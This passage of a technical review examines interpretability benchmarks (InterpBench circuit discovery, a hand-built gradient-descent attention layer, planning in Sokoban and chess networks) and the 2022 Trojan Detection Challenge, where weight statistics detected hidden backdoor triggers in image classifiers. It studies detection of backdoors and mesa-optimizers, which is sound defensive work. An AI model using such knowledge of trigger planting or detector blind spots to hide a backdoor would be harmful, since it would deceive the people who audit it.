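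A matching histogram rules out some of the crudest shortcuts, such as counting zeros, but it probably reflects gradient descent more than the circuit. Networks that start from similar random weights and are trained in similar ways may end up with similar distributions whatever the training objective.

The ablation test is better evidence because it runs the network, but it measures only how accuracy falls as ACDC removes more components. Two networks can lose accuracy at similar thresholds while computing their answers differently. The natural networks in this comparison also learned small algorithmic tasks, so even a perfect match with them would not show that the circuits resemble those of a language model.

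### How the ranking of methods changed

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 models, scoring each by its AUROC over connections. They included ACDC and Subnetwork Probing (SP), which had both done well in earlier tests. They ran SP in its original form, which switches off components, and in a version that switches off single connections. The fourth method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from another input. The fifth, EAP with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two values.

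The table compares each method with ACDC. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen model is higher than the other method's score on a randomly chosen model. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size in favor of ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| SP on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| SP on connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
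| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC beats SP on components. This is the clearest change from earlier work, as Conmy and colleagues had found the two about equally good on circuits worked out by hand. EAP with integrated gradients is statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

On connections, the difference between ACDC and SP has a significant p-value but a negligible effect size. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired rank test, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.541 with two groups of 16 scores. The published p-values are much closer to those of a paired test, which compares the methods model by model. If they used a paired test, ACDC's lead over SP on connections is fairly consistent but small.

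ACDC's lead over SP is much larger when SP works on components than when it works on connections, and part of this difference may come from the scoring. SP on components doesn't evaluate connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as part of the circuit whenever SP had included both of the components it joins. This rule adds every connection between two circuit components, including ones that the circuit does not use. The difference between the two versions of SP suggests that the unit of analysis matters at least as much as the search method.

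### Small gradients

Gupta and colleagues inspected the SIIT models by hand and found very small gradients. They suspect this is because they trained each model until it was perfect on both intervention tests. SP and EAP depend on gradients, while ACDC measures the effect of each replacement directly, so this artifact may account for some of ACDC's lead.

A component can have a large effect even where the gradient is small. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−20(a − 0.5))), where a is the component's output. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the probability from almost 0 to almost 1. But the slope at a = 1 is only about 0.0009, so EAP would estimate the effect at 0.0009 instead of about 1. Averaging the slope over many points between 0 and 1 gives about 1, which may be why integrated gradients work well on these models.

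If all the gradients shrank by the same factor, EAP would still rank the connections correctly, so the damage must come from gradients that shrink unevenly or become so small that numerical error matters.

An artifact can let a poor method score well on Tracr models, but on InterpBench an artifact may make a good method score badly. A gradient-based method could fail on InterpBench and still work on networks with ordinary gradients. This weakens Gupta and colleagues' claim that a method which cannot recover circuits in such simple models will not give faithful results on large language models.

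### Off-circuit components and zero ablation

The strictness loss penalizes an off-circuit component only if replacing its output with its output from another input changes the answer. A component that adds the same constant on every input therefore goes unpenalized, but setting its output to zero (zero ablation) removes the constant and may change the answer. In 8 of the 16 models, at least one off-circuit component had an effect under zero ablation. The worst case was a model that subtracts the fraction of closing parentheses from the fraction of opening ones. Half of its off-circuit components each changed at least 75% of the answers when zeroed. In a model that detects spam keywords, zeroing the circuit's own component changed no answers, while zeroing one off-circuit component changed 10%.

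Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the Tracr answer keys, which also depend on the type of ablation.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found in the same InterpBench model. It counts how often the worse circuit scores better on faithfulness, the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full network's behavior. For ACDC circuits, this happened in 8.4% of comparisons when the evaluation replaced ablated activations with activations from other inputs, and in 51.9% when it replaced them with zeros. Selecting ACDC circuits by faithfulness under zero ablation was therefore about as reliable as choosing at random.

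Replacing many components together can lower accuracy even when the replacement values are not zeros. When Gupta and colleagues set all off-circuit components to their mean activations, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. In the model that computes the fraction of x's, it fell to 0%, although no single component had changed more than 9% of the answers. They counted an answer as changed if it moved by 0.05 or more. Accuracy was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is a generous margin for a fraction between 0 and 1. The drop means that the answer key is more reliable for one component at a time than for the whole circuit in isolation. It does not prove that the off-circuit components take part in the computation, because such a large intervention can push any network into unfamiliar activations.

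### A tightly confined circuit

SIIT also makes the circuit unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network. In the model that finds the recipient of an object, replacing a circuit component changes 48% to 100% of the answers, while replacing any other component changes at most 0.1%. Any cutoff between 0.1% and 48% therefore identifies the circuit perfectly.

Gupta and colleagues made the same measurement on the hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small, which performs the full version of the task. Circuit components changed 2.8% of the answers on average and off-circuit components 0.9%, but some off-circuit components had larger effects than some circuit components, so no cutoff could separate the two groups. The comparison leaves out the first MLP, which changed 99.9% of the answers but has no clear label in the hand-found circuit. Gupta and colleagues suggest the effects are small because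 GPT-2 may spread the task over more components or have backups for some of them. Errors in the hand-found circuit could also explain part of the overlap.

The sharp separation is therefore an artifact of the training. It could let a detector score well by ranking components by their individual effects, even if the detector would miss a circuit whose components can compensate for one another. A detector might also do well on InterpBench by ranking components by how much their outputs vary, without tracing how the network reaches its answer. Gupta and colleagues expect the strictness loss to make off-circuit components roughly constant on the task's inputs, whereas components of a language model that play no part in one task are usually used for others.

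Each InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas language models use the same components for many. These single-task models have too few features to show much superposition, so Gupta and colleagues did not use them to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating features that share directions.

### Several circuits in one network

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, tried to remove the restriction to one task. They trained transformers in which several known circuits share MLPs but not attention heads, hoping to get polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Their tasks include checking whether parentheses balance and removing repeated letters. An extra token at the start of the input names the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it.

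Combining tasks made the interventions harder to define. If an interchange replaces the task token, the network may have to apply the parentheses program to letters, for which that program has no defined output. Anders and Garriga-Alonso substituted random tokens from the right vocabulary to avoid this.

They also changed the training. The original strictness loss replaces one off-circuit component at a time, and they worried that two such components could learn to compensate for each other, each active while the other is replaced. Their version replaces each off-circuit component with 50% probability, so training often replaces several at once. They also combined the three losses into one update, which works if the optimizer gives less weight to past gradients. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they added later. The changes may make those answer keys more reliable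 than those of the 16 models they tested, but no direct comparison is available.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic or to test sparse autoencoders on the models. They point out that if an autoencoder did not find the expected features, it would be hard to tell whether the autoencoder or the planting was the cause.

They also reviewed the InterpBench tasks available at the time and concluded that some did not work as intended and that others were pure memorization. They considered only five models the most robust: those for the fraction of x's, the difference between parentheses, token frequency, consecutive duplicates and unique tokens. The published measurements partly support this concern. In 8 of the 16 main models, all circuit components have the same effect to two decimals under mean ablation, as they would if the circuit had only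 one component. Several of these tasks need only a lookup table, such as deciding whether a word has an odd or even number of letters.

### Later use of the benchmark

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method called CircuitLasso on 16 InterpBench cases. On 11 of them, the paper reports exactly the same average number of errors for CircuitLasso as for EAP with integrated gradients. CircuitLasso wrongly included 0.44 connections per case and missed 1.90, compared with 0.54 and 1.65 for the other method. These differences are well below one connection per case, so the benchmark gives little reason to prefer either method on accuracy.

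Extending the collection has proved difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to train networks on 30 more TracrBench programs with SIIT. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs, which left eight usable networks. Checking the networks helps keep the labels accurate, but it also selects for circuits that SIIT can easily install, which may not be typical of circuits that form in ordinary training.

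*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes the concern about whether results transfer to naturally trained transformers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) offers a partial check because it includes both planted and pretrained networks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own model with SIIT to identify the recipient of an object, instead of using the 86 existing models, and also tested pretrained language models on this task.

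They could calculate an AUROC for the planted circuit, but the language models have no known circuit to compare against. For those models, they measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit matches the full network's preference between the two candidate answers and 0 if it does no better than a network with everything ablated. They plotted faithfulness against circuit size and took the area between the curve and 1 as the circuit's distance from the full network, so lower is better.

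| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC | GPT-2 small, distance | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Replacing each connection's value | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP, integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
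| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP with integrated gradients over activations does well on all three networks, so some results carry over. On this planted circuit, plain EAP scores between the two versions with integrated gradients, although it performed poorly on the models of Gupta and colleagues. Small gradients may therefore be a bigger problem in some SIIT models than in others. ACDC was not tested, so these results do not show whether its lead carries over.

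Other results differ sharply between the planted circuit and the language models. Information flow routes, a method that looks for similar vectors instead of intervening, matches integrated gradients over inputs on the planted circuit but does far worse on both language models. EAP scores higher on the planted circuit with mean activations than with activations from other inputs, but its distance on GPT-2 small is almost ten times as large with mean activations. Part of that reversal comes from the scoring, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated the language-model circuits with activations from other inputs.

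The strangest result comes from the method that replaces each connection's value and measures the effect exactly. It scores best on GPT-2 small but below random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many together. Neither explanation makes clear why connections outside the circuit would tend to rank above those inside it. Although a low distance doesn't guarantee that a method found GPT-2's true circuit, anyone who screened methods on the planted circuit would have rejected the one that scored best on GPT-2 small.

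## Gradient descent written by hand into attention weights

The Tracr and InterpBench models count, sort and compare letters, but none of them runs an optimization process. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest example of a hand-planted optimizer, a set of attention weights that performs one step of gradient descent on examples in the network's input.

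They wanted to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They hypothesize that the network fits a small inner model to the examples while it processes them, and they call transformers that do this mesa-optimizers.

### The construction

The inner model is linear and predicts Wx for an input x. Given N examples (x_i, y_i), its loss is

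L(W) = 1/(2N) Σ ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wx_i − y_i) x_iᵀ

The network cannot change its own weights while it runs, so the construction changes the data. After the step, the error on example j is (W + ΔW)x_j − y_j, which equals Wx_j − (y_j − ΔWx_j). Subtracting ΔWx_j from each answer y_j therefore has the same effect on the loss as adding ΔW to the weights.

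Each token holds one example, e_j = (x_j, y_j). The layer uses linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score:

e_j ← e_j + P Σ (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i)ᵀ(W_Q e_j)

Von Oswald and colleagues chose these matrices, where I is the identity matrix and W₀ holds the inner model's starting weights:

```
W_K = W_Q = | I   0 |      W_V = | 0    0 |      P = (η/N) I
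            | 0   0 |            | W₀  −I |
```

W_K and W_Q keep only the inputs, so the score between examples i and j is x_iᵀx_j. W_V computes the inner model's error on example i, which is W₀x_i − y_i. The layer leaves x_j unchanged and adds the following to y_j:

(η/N) Σ (W₀x_i − y_i) x_iᵀx_j = −ΔWx_j

This is exactly the change that one gradient step requires. The query, an input x whose answer the network must predict, enters as (x, −W₀x). The layer changes the second entry to −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and multiplying that by −1 gives the updated model's prediction. Only the examples supply keys and values, so the query does not affect the fit.

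### A one-dimensional example

With a starting slope of 0, the errors at the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) are −2 and −4, so the gradient is ½(−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the slope increases by 0.2 × 5 to 1.0, and the loss falls from 5 to 1.25.

In the attention layer, η/N is 0.1, and a query with x = 3 enters as (3, 0). Its scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The layer adds 0.1 × (3 × −2 + 6 × −4) = −3 to the query's second entry. Multiplying that entry by −1 gives 3, the prediction at x = 3 for a slope of 1.0.

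The layer also changes the examples' answers from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the remaining errors. A second copy of the layer then adds 0.1 × (3 × −1 + 6 × −2) = −1.5 to the query, for a prediction of 4.5. This matches a second step of gradient descent, which would raise the slope to 1.5. In general, K stacked layers perform K steps.

But the first layer's calculation can be described more simply, as weighting each example's answer by how well its input matches the query and adding up the results: 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single layer starting from W₀ = 0 amounts to kernel smoothing, a standard method of predicting from similar examples, but they consider this view limited because it covers only one layer. For one layer, though, "takes a gradient step" and "looks up similar examples" describe the same function, so no detector could tell them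 apart.

The layer also never calculates the loss or compares alternatives. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer only if a fixed update rule counts as search.

### Trained transformers and the construction

Hand-written weights show only that a transformer can perform gradient descent. To see whether training finds the same solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer with one head. For each task, they drew a random linear function with ten inputs and one output, and gave the layer ten noiseless examples and a query. The loss measured only the error on the query. Every training step used new functions, so the layer had to learn a general way of fitting a function to the examples.

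After its learning rate was tuned, the constructed layer had the same loss as the trained layer on 10,000 validation tasks and made almost identical predictions. Both got worse in the same way when inputs went beyond the range used in training.

The trained weights also looked like the constructed ones once their scale was corrected. Only two matrix products, W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V, affect the output, and it stays the same if one is multiplied by a number and the other is divided by it. A layer using the average of the trained and constructed products had the same loss. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar predictions are, because averaging the weights of two different mechanisms would usually produce a layer that implements neither.

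The match was looser for transformers with several layers, which outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also replaces each input x_j with (I − γXXᵀ)x_j, where X contains all the inputs and γ is a tuned number. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. For example, if XXᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and γ is 0.1, the new eigenvalues are 4 × 0.6² = 1.44 and 1 × 0.9² = 0.81. Their ratio falls from 4 to about 1.8, so one learning rate suits both directions better.

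A two-layer network that used the same weights in both layers matched GD++ in both its predictions and its weights. A five-layer network with separate weights matched the predictions only after a learning rate and a γ were tuned for each layer, and averaging its weights with the hand-constructed ones usually raised the loss. Agreement was also worse with softmax attention and layer normalization, which standard transformers have.

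The construction also requires each input and its answer to be in the same token, but text usually has them in separate tokens. In a two-layer network trained on separate tokens, the first layer seemed to copy each answer next to its input, and the second seemed to take one gradient step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax.

Later theory helps explain the one-layer result. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved in 2023 that one step of gradient descent is the optimal in-context learner for a single layer of linear self-attention, so successful training on such tasks should produce it. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) concerns a version of gradient descent that, like GD++, rescales different directions by different amounts. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the idea from regression to classification, but claims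 only that transformers "may" learn to classify by gradient descent on a model built from similarities between examples. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) objects that accounts based on constructed weights depend on linear regression and an assumed token format.

### The objection from real language models

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes what a transformer can do from what language models actually do. The construction and the regression experiments show that some weights perform gradient descent on some tasks, but not that ordinary pretraining produces such weights. The regression networks were trained on sequences of solved examples from the same family of functions used to test them, while language models are trained to predict the next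 word of ordinary text.

Shen and colleagues then compare the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model whose token vectors have 4,096 entries. If x and y each have that size, W_K has 8,192 rows and columns, and only 4,096 of its roughly 67 million entries are non-zero, so more than 99.99% are zeros. W_V is about 75% zeros even if W₀ has none. They found that the share of LLaMA's weights below a small threshold was much lower than the construction requires.

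They raise two further problems with the weights. P contains the factor η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples in the prompt, and it becomes infinite when there are no examples. In GPT-J, another language model, the ability to classify news articles from examples stayed about the same over a stretch of training while the weights kept changing. This ability therefore cannot depend on one exact set of weights.

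Shen and colleagues compared the behavior of LLaMA-7B with examples in its prompt to that of the same model fine-tuned on those examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only W_V in one layer, where the construction would put the inner model. The tests used four text-classification datasets and one to eight examples. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most likely next tokens two models had in common, and how similar the probabilities of those shared tokens were.

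All three measures showed a clear gap between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting was also more accurate in most settings. On news articles, fine-tuning the whole model reached an accuracy of 0.42 with eight examples and only 0.69 with 512. Prompting was much more sensitive to the order of the examples. Full-batch gradient descent is unaffected by order because it averages over the examples, and even variants that can depend on order were less sensitive than prompting.

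### How much of the objection survives

The sparsity comparison is the weakest part of the objection. Von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only the products W_KᵀW_Q and PW_V need to match the construction. Shen and colleagues measured W_K, W_Q and W_V separately, even though two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

Even the product need not be sparse if the network stores its tokens in rotated coordinates. In the one-dimensional example, W_KᵀW_Q has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If x lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of the first axis, the product has the rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its rank is still 1, and with the other matrices rotated to match, the layer takes the same gradient step. A large model could also run the inner regression in a small part of its token vector and use the other weights for something else. The sparsity is therefore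 an artifact of how the construction was written down, and its absence from LLaMA is little evidence against gradient descent.

The argument from order is stronger, but it rules out only exact gradient descent. Tokens in most language models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and under this restriction even the hand-built layers depend on order. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), two stacked layers with η/N = 0.1 and W₀ = 0 predict 3.78 at x = 3. Reversing the examples gives 3.84, because whichever example comes first has its answer updated without information from the other. So a network could be sensitive to order and still do something close to gradient descent, although this small difference doesn't show that the effect would be as large as in LLaMA.

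The fine-tuning comparison is also less conclusive than it looks. Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of fine-tuned checkpoints shared few likely tokens, even though gradient descent produced all of them. The prompted model's low overlap with these checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that it learns by a different algorithm. They also say they could not search every set of weights that might contain an inner model.

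None of these replies provides evidence that pretrained language models perform gradient descent on their prompts. The difference in training remains, and von Oswald and colleagues say their findings are limited to small transformers and simple regression problems. Even within regression, according to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved like ordinary least squares, which finds the best fit directly. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence an open hypothesis and admit that the universal version they argue against may be too strong.

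### Learned planning in Sokoban

Networks that learned to plan through training, such as the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, are a different kind of test case. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to look for this network's plans. They guessed that a planner would represent, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activations predicted both far better than probes given only the board. The decoded plans became more accurate when the network had to wait five steps before acting.

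To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with randomly initialized probes as a control.

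| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network stores each part of the plan at the position of the square it concerns, since reading the activations of the eight surrounding squares barely improved the probes. The plan isn't confined to one layer, because the probes worked about equally well in all three. Taufeeque and colleagues could later change the network's moves more reliably by editing the channels that store the plan than by using probes, with success rates of 86.3% and 82.5% for box movements. They also made the convolution weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which allowed a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

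It is less clear whether this planner is also an optimizer. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They could not find a representation of each plan's value, and the network's use of extra thinking time did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

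In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They found that channels for competing directions suppress each other until the strongest wins, and argued that a channel's activation works somewhat like a value. They now call the network an "agentic" mesa-optimizer, a label they say does not fit transformers that do linear regression in context. However, the activations do not reflect path length, even though training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step. The network tends to choose short paths because they connect to the target first. The evidence for planning is therefore strong, but the network counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition only if "explicitly represented objective" is read fairly loosely.

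### Learned look-ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the engine's external search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solves and a weaker version does not.

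They replaced the activation on one square with its activation from a slightly altered board. In layer 10, doing this on the square where the player's following move would land lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from replacing the activation on any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the altered square and the current move's landing square. A probe predicted where the following move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

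One attention head often carries information from the following move's landing square to the current move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting a single attention weight in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, even though the network has about 1.5 million such weights on each board. Other heads also contribute to the look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads, out of 360, that follow the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, spread fairly evenly through the layers. Blocking information from the following move's landing square in the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

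Nobody planted this mechanism, but the network learned from games in which an earlier model used search, so its training data may have encouraged look-ahead. The experiments cover only difficult puzzles and follow a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares alternative lines, which is what they would call search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override the look-ahead. A detector could therefore correctly detect look-ahead in a position where it doesn't determine the network's move.

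### What a detector tuned to the hand-built layer would find

The simplest detector would count zeros. With ten inputs, one output and W₀ = 0, the hand-built layer's W_K has 10 non-zero entries out of 121, and its W_V has one. This detector could easily miss a trained layer that takes the same gradient step, because nothing in training favors sparsity in the separate matrices.

A better detector would multiply the matrices together and check whether W_KᵀW_Q is close to a multiple of the identity on the inputs and zero elsewhere, and whether PW_V has one large entry, which acts on the answers. This should find the trained one-layer network. It would be less reliable on the five-layer networks, whose weights usually could not be averaged with the construction, and rotated coordinates would hide the pattern. Comparing the network's predictions on regression examples with those of gradient steps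 would work in more cases, if the comparison included variants such as GD++.

Probably none of these detectors would recognize planning in the Sokoban network. The network has no attention layers, so there is no W_K or W_Q to inspect. Its input is a board rather than a list of examples with answers, so the regression test does not apply either. The convolution weights that extend its paths also look nothing like the hand-built matrices.

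The chess network has attention, but its look-ahead gives no reason to expect an identity matrix. The hand-built layer gives high scores to similar inputs, while the head that Jenner and colleagues found connects two squares because of the moves that will be played there. Some head in the network might match the pattern by chance or for an unrelated reason, but that would not be evidence of look-ahead. A head that looks up similar tokens could also trigger the detector, since one layer of the construction does the same thing.

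Unlike the zero counts, the pattern in the matrix products also appeared after ordinary training on regression tasks, so it is a real sign of one algorithm in one kind of network. But the planners work toward a goal without it, so a perfect score on hand-built layers would be little evidence that a detector can find optimizers in general.

The Sokoban and chess networks can serve as natural positives for detectors of planning or look-ahead, though whether they are optimizers is disputed. They are also difficult test cases, because a detector meant for arbitrary networks would have to work without the guesses about where to look that helped the researchers who studied these networks. Bush and colleagues chose the concepts for their probes in advance, and Jenner and colleagues started from the hypothesis that the network stores future moves on the squares involved.

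## The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge: detection from layer statistics

The zero-counting detectors in the previous sections were hypothetical, but in 2022 a team won the main track of a public competition partly with a detector that used only simple statistics of each layer's weights. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition, which was part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Existing detectors often reached AUROCs above 90% on known trojans, but some theoretical work suggested that attackers could make trojans much harder to find. The organizers wanted to test detectors on trojans that someone had tried to hide.

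### The networks and the rules

The detection track used 3,000 image classifiers, half of which contained a trojan. The organizers trained them on four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and GTSRB (German road signs). The MNIST classifiers were five-layer convolutional networks, the CIFAR classifiers were Wide Residual Networks (a larger convolutional design), and the GTSRB classifiers were vision transformers.

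In half of the trojaned networks, the trigger is a patch of random black and white pixels. In the other half, it is a random pattern blended into the whole image. The organizers chose a target class at random for each network, and the network predicts that class for any image with the trigger. They also made the trojans harder to detect than standard ones, partly by fine-tuning the trojaned networks from clean ones instead of training them from scratch.

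Participants received 1,000 networks labeled "clean" or "trojaned", 250 for each dataset. They then scored 1,000 validation networks and finally 1,000 test networks, whose labels the organizers kept secret. Each team could make only five submissions on the test set. Participants could run the networks on ordinary images, but they did not have the triggers. The rules on the official website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), banned training additional networks because that would have favored teams with more computing power.

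### Near-perfect scores from simple statistics

The winning team, three employees of the financial company Exness, reached an AUROC of 99.98%. The teams QCRI and HRI followed with 99.96% and 99.5%. The test set had 500 clean and 500 trojaned networks, which makes 250,000 pairs of one clean and one trojaned network, and Exness ranked all but about 50 of these pairs correctly.

The organizers' three baselines did far worse. They are well-known detectors that all run the network:

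- Neural Cleanse (73.7%) searches for a small change to the input that makes the network predict a given class.
- MNTD (63.4%) learns a set of test inputs, together with a classifier that judges a network by its outputs on them.
- ABS (62.9%) stimulates neurons and looks for abnormal responses.

Some of the gap may come from how the organizers implemented the baselines. They wrote their own version of Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS to the competition's networks. Co-organizer Mantas Mazeika wrote in an October 2022 forum post, *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), that the organizers had not yet checked either version with the original developers.

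Exness computed simple summary statistics of the parameters in each layer and trained simple regression models on the combined statistics for each network. According to Mazeika and colleagues, this did well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. They do not mention using it on GTSRB, specify the statistics or give the method a separate score. The score of 99.98% covers all four datasets, and most winning teams used different methods for different datasets. Exness' *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022) mentions three solutions to the main task. So the layer statistics were an important part of the winning entry but probably not all of it.

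Summary statistics reduce a very large number of weights to a short list, which matters when only 250 labeled networks are available per dataset. They also don't depend on the order of the neurons. Two networks that start from different random weights may store the same feature in different places, so comparing them weight by weight is misleading, but the mean or maximum of a layer's weights stays the same however its neurons are arranged. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) raised the AUC of a linear classifier on the competition's MNIST networks from 0.54 to 0.87, mainly by sorting the weights within each layer.

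A hypothetical example shows how such small differences can produce an almost perfect score. Suppose the weights in one layer have a standard deviation of 0.0500 in the average clean network and 0.0496 in the average trojaned one, a difference of 0.8%, which is too small to notice by looking at individual weights. Suppose also that this number follows a normal distribution among networks of the same kind, with a standard deviation of about 0.0002. The averages of the two groups are then two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 92%. If five layers each provide independent evidence of this strength, combining them gives about 99.9%.

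The calculation is the same whether the trojan or something else about the training caused the 0.8%.

### The trojan or its training history

Mazeika and colleagues find the success of these methods surprising. They suggest it may be hard to insert a trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, and they call this "good news for defenders". If they are right, the layer statistics reflect something that a trojan needs, or at least something that nearly always comes with one.

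The classifier may instead have learned how these trojaned networks were made. The organizers fine-tuned them from clean networks, which gave them an additional stage of training. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether the clean networks in the dataset received an equivalent stage, and the website has no information on this either. The answer may be in the code of the competition's starter kit, to which the website refers readers for further details of the attacks. If the clean networks did not get the extra training, a classifier could separate the two groups by detecting fine-tuning alone.

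Extra training could easily produce a difference like the one in the example. Many training procedures use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step removes 0.0005% of a weight and other updates don't offset this, 1,600 additional steps shrink it by 0.8%. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning changed a language model's weights in nearly the same way as poisoned fine-tuning, so a fair comparison needs clean networks with a matching training history.

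The organizers' modifications may also have left marks. These changes made the trojans harder for the baselines to detect, but also made the training of the trojaned networks more unusual. An attacker who used a simpler method would not leave those marks.

The best evidence for the organizers' explanation comes from networks outside the competition. Huster and colleagues trained 400 clean and trojaned networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, so the trojaned ones had no separate fine-tuning stage. Their classifier, given sorted weights, needed only 20 training networks to exceed an AUC of 0.95. It also mostly worked on trojans with a different kind of trigger from those in training, with AUCs from 0.83 to 1.0. So learning a trojan can by itself change the weights detectably, at least in small networks.

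However, the results were mixed in the US government's TrojAI program, which tested trojan detectors in a series of rounds. The same classifier reached AUCs of 0.89 to 1.00 in five rounds but only 0.52, close to chance, in a round where the training and test networks came from different distributions. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) reports a similar problem with another classifier based on weight features. That classifier did well on MNIST networks after training on the more complex TrojAI networks, but did not do well on TrojAI networks after training on MNIST networks. If these classifiers had found a mark that every trojan must leave, they should have transferred more reliably, although such a mark might look different from one architecture to another.

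The competition's conditions also favored this kind of detector. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on TrojAI (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. On large, complex models, the traces of a trojan become too faint to stand out statistically. The 2022 networks were small, and participants had hundreds of labeled examples from the same source as the test set.

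I think the evidence supports a weaker claim than the organizers made, namely that some trojans mark the weights. We don't know how much of the 99.98% came from those marks and how much came from the training history.

The difference matters even in security, where marks of planting can be useful because someone plants every malicious trojan. A detector that responds to fine-tuning would flag the many networks that developers fine-tune for harmless reasons, and it could miss a trojaned network trained from scratch.

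### A loophole in the validation networks

This dataset had at least one shortcut, which a participant found. In July 2022, mmazeika announced a loophole in the detection track's validation networks (*Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, 2022). The organizers deleted all earlier submissions from the leaderboard, released a new validation set and banned features that are "clearly loopholes", giving differences in Python classes and a counter called `num_batches_tracked` as examples.

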